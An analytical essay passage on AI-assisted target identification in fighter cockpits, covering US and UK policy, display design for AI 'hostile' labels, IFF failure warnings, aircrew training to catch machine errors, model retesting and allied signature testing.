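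The policy has covered enemy deception from the start. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. It is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which damage people or objects that operators did not intend as targets. Shooting down an airliner because of a false label would seem to fit that definition, even though the pilot meant to hit that contact.

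The 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. That deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether a new text is in force. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the update was pending in July, and people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

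CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a possible gap for labels sent over a data link, because the classifier that produces them may run on an unarmed aircraft or on the ground, but its errors can still lead a pilot to fire.

US doctrine may also change what pilots have to do with a label. An April 2026 revision envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revision also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In such a system, a cockpit display could label a contact "hostile" unless the pilot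 objects, instead of leaving it "unknown" until the pilot accepts the AI's label. The contact would then be labelled hostile even if the pilot was too busy to respond.

Britain's rules have a wider scope. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, appeared in November 2024 and covers AI across defence, including systems that aren't weapons. Project teams must assess ethical risks and make named people responsible for them. Like the American directive, the policy leaves most decisions about a particular cockpit display to its designers and testers.

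### One contact, shown badly and well

Suppose the contact at 20 miles is sending a radar signal that the pilot's AI matches to an enemy type. A second fighter running the same AI model receives the same signal and sends its own "hostile" label over the data link. Four of the 20 nearby aircraft known to be friendly have stopped answering IFF.

A pilot has 35 seconds to decide whether to fire on a contact that hasn't replied to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. A bad display turns the contact's symbol red and shows "hostile 98%" beside it, a figure just above the threshold for firing. It doesn't show that the figure counts one model's output twice, or that the IFF system may be failing.

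On a good display, the symbol stays "unknown", with a small mark for the AI's label. Three short lines appear beside it:

- AI: hostile, from radar signal, 4 seconds old
- Link: hostile, same model and signal
- IFF: no reply, 4 of 20 friends also silent

The software counts the two labels as one piece of evidence and ignores the missing reply while the IFF is in doubt. It shows a probability of 62 percent and marks the contact as one source short, so the pilot asks the controller for a declaration. This display takes longer to read and, in the five cases out of eight where the AI is right, leaves an enemy unlabelled for longer.

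### What the good display changes

Showing the AI's label separately from the fused one prevents a single combined figure from hiding the AI's mistakes. If the existing library returns "unknown" and the AI returns "hostile", the pilot can see that they disagree. However, the pilot then has to combine the labels, which software does better when it has information about which sources are independent. The display also has to show when both labels come from the same signal. The case for separate labels rests mostly on calculation so far, since there seems to be no published experiment comparing them with merged ones in a fighter.

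Marking the source and age of evidence guards against copied labels and stale replies. An aircraft at 500 knots flies 5.6 miles in 40 seconds, so software that treats a 40-second-old friendly reply as current could attach it to an enemy flying 5 miles behind the friend. But showing a source and an age for each of 30 contacts would add 60 items to the screen, so designers might reduce clutter by showing them only for the contact the pilot has selected. The Swedish experiment with graphs of sensor values suggests that such detail can improve classification, though the pilots took longer than with text alone.

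A warning that IFF is failing would have helped the crew of the Gettysburg, who didn't know their display was faulty. Software could produce one by checking how many aircraft already identified as friendly show a reply. Suppose there are 20 such aircraft, each with a 95 percent chance of showing a reply when the system works normally. A warning triggered by four or more aircraft showing no reply would then appear falsely in only 1.6 percent of checks. If the system began losing half of all replies, the warning would appear in 99.9 percent of checks.

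The method works less well with fewer friendly aircraft nearby. With only four, a warning triggered by two silent aircraft would be false about as rarely (1.4 percent of checks) but would catch the same fault only 69 percent of the time. A data link is easier to monitor because its participants report their positions regularly, so a gap in those reports is a sign of trouble. But any warning also gives the pilot a reason to dismiss an aircraft's silence when that aircraft really is an enemy.

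Software that readily marks contacts "unknown" is less likely to force an unfamiliar signal into one of the categories it was trained on. In the earlier example, of every 700 contacts marked 90 percent hostile, 630 are hostile and 70 are not. Of the same 700, 100 send unfamiliar signals. Marking those 100 "unknown" removes 40 of the 70 wrong labels but also 60 of the 630 right ones. Whether this helps depends on what pilots do next. If they ask for a second source, they may still identify many of the 60 as hostile. If they learn to ignore "unknown" contacts, an enemy could get close by sending unusual signals.

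The demonstrator has a similar option, a button for further investigation. Pilots need one too, but pressing it has to start something useful, such as pointing another sensor at the contact or sending the controller a request. Otherwise, it only delays the decision while the contact gets closer.

Showing conflicts between sources can reveal both faults and deception, but pilots may ignore the alerts if there are too many. Designers could limit alerts to conflicts that affect the decision, using the same method of leaving out one source at a time. If the probability stays on the same side of 98 percent whichever source the software leaves out, the display can keep the conflict in the background. If leaving out one source moves the probability across 98 percent, the display should show the conflict prominently. However, if an enemy fooled most of the sources, leaving out the remaining accurate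 one might not change the result, and the display would then play down the best clue that something was wrong.

### Training with wrong proposals

Pilots can also practise catching a machine's mistakes. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 40 military aircrew in a virtual-reality cockpit. During a 15-minute low-level flight, participants received ten proposals from simulated drones. Each described a target's position relative to a reference point, and half of the descriptions were false. Participants had up to 10 seconds to judge whether each one was correct.

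Eighteen participants then spent 45 minutes on a computer making 160 such judgements, with feedback after each. The other 22 had no training. Everyone flew again the next day.

| | Errors on first flight | Errors on second flight | Average time on first flight | Average time on second flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Untrained | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

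Guessing would produce about 50 percent errors, so the aircrew's checks were nearly worthless at first. This is a reason for caution about relying on people to catch a machine's mistakes, although these aircrew were young and the task was unfamiliar. The training helped a lot, given that it took only 45 minutes. But it taught a spatial judgement, not how to tell friends from enemies, and the researchers tested its effect only a day later.

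Even the trained participants were wrong a quarter of the time. Suppose trained pilots who check an AI's "hostile" labels accept a quarter of the wrong ones and reject a quarter of the right ones. If 9,500 of 10,000 labels are right, pilots who accept them all would fire on 500 aircraft that aren't hostile. Pilots who check would fire on only 125 of those, 375 fewer, but would spare 2,375 enemies. Checking would be worthwhile only if firing on an aircraft that isn't hostile is more than about 6.3 times as bad as sparing an enemy (2,375/375).

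If instructors make half the aid's proposals false in training, people get plenty of practice at finding mistakes but may learn to distrust an aid that is nearly always right in real use. Instructors could start with many errors and then reduce them to a realistic rate. At one wrong label in 20, a session of 160 judgements would still include eight errors. The training has to include contacts whose evidence contradicts the label, because a pilot can't learn to detect a mistake that nothing on the display or the radio reveals.

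### Retesting and recording

After each update, engineers need enough recordings to tell whether the model has got worse. Suppose a model mislabels 3 percent of non-hostile contacts, and retraining doubles that to 6 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, engineers need about 260 independent recordings of non-hostile aircraft. A computer can run the model on these quickly, so the test needn't add much time to retraining, which Lockheed reports takes minutes. The main expense is collecting the recordings, which engineers have to keep out of the training data.

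Waiting for test results would leave pilots without the new model. An air force could instead run the old and new models together and show "unknown" when they disagree. That would limit the damage from a bad update, but pilots would get less benefit from a good one until testing was finished.

Recording what the pilot saw makes it possible to count errors in service and settle disputes about them. For example, a recording could have settled what IFF reply the lead F-15 pilot saw before the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown. Testers can also run a new model on recordings of real encounters to see which labels would have changed.

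A recorder needs storage and creates a security risk, because an enemy could recover both the signals and the model's answers from a crashed fighter. Pilots may also become defensive if every hesitation could end up in a disciplinary file. The US military already separates some safety investigations from disciplinary ones for a similar reason. A recorder helps prevention most when its data reach the people who test the software as well as the people assigning blame.

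### Seconds that can kill the pilot

Checking evidence takes time that an enemy can use to fire first. In the study by Hurault and colleagues, one simple check took 6 to 8 seconds. At the closing speed in the invented encounter, the contact gets about 2 miles closer in that time. Koch and Grohs put the SA-22's time from acquiring a target to launching at about 4 to 6 seconds, so a pilot within its range could be under fire before finishing one check.

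How much delay a check is worth depends on how often the "hostile" label is right. Suppose a check catches half of the wrong "hostile" labels and never makes a pilot reject a correct one, and that losing the pilot's own aircraft is as bad as shooting down one that isn't hostile. The delay gives a hostile contact a greater chance of shooting the pilot down. The last column of the table shows how large that increase can be before the check causes more aircraft losses than it prevents.

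| Probability that the contact is hostile | Not hostile, out of 1,000 | Saved by checking | Added risk at which checking stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 375 | 188 | 30% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 98.1% | 19 | 9 | about 1% |

The objection is therefore strong when a contact has two independent labels and weak when it has only one. The table counts aircraft rather than lives, so if the contact might be an airliner with 200 people aboard, checking is worth far more risk than the table suggests.

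But a pilot can make this trade sensibly only if the figure is right. When the software counts one label twice, it shows 98.1 percent for a contact that belongs in the first row. The pilot then skips a check that would justify accepting about thirty times as much risk as the display implies. Seeing that the two labels share a source takes a few seconds and could prevent this mistake.

Designers can also save time by having software compare sources before the label changes, without distracting the pilot. Training, retesting and recording take none of the pilot's time in combat.

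As a compromise, the display could show only the essentials when a missile may be approaching. Letting the software's own threat label trigger the change would be dangerous, because a wrong label would then hide the evidence against it, much as the wrong label on the Tornado removed the safeguards for aircraft. It would be safer to let the pilot choose the simpler view, or to require separate evidence of a launch, such as the heat of a rocket motor.

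### Testing with allied aircraft

Koch proposes real-life tests and objective third-party audits before such systems enter service. For an identification model, an audit would need the signatures of allied aircraft, meaning their characteristic radar echoes and radio signals. The most important test uses an allied aircraft with its transponder off, because the pilot then depends most on the other evidence.

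Testers could begin with recordings. To be 95 percent confident that the model mislabels fewer than 3 percent of one type of allied jet, they need 99 independent recordings of that type without a false alarm, or 990 recordings for ten types. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 recordings of each type. The recordings have to come from different flights, angles and radar modes, since 99 samples from one afternoon might all share the same peculiarities.

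Joint exercises offer a more realistic test than clean recordings. Allied pilots could fly towards an F-35 with their transponders off and change radar modes on the way, while observers count how often the display shows "hostile". Such flights are expensive, but unlike recordings, they also test the data link, the pilot's response and how the system matches signals to tracks.

The strongest objection to sharing signatures is secrecy. An ally may not want even its friends to have recordings of its wartime radar modes, because a leak would help an enemy jam or imitate them. The ally could instead keep the recordings, run the model in its own laboratory and return only the error counts. But the manufacturer would then have to hand over its model, which an enemy could also exploit if it leaked. A joint laboratory that both governments trust might be easier to arrange. Keeping the recordings from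 the developers also prevents them from tuning the model to pass the test.

More recordings will not eliminate every misidentification. If an ally and an enemy fly the same aircraft with the same radar, their signatures may be identical. A model that labels the ally's aircraft "friendly" would then label the enemy's "friendly" too, so testers should pass a model on these contacts only if it labels them "unknown".
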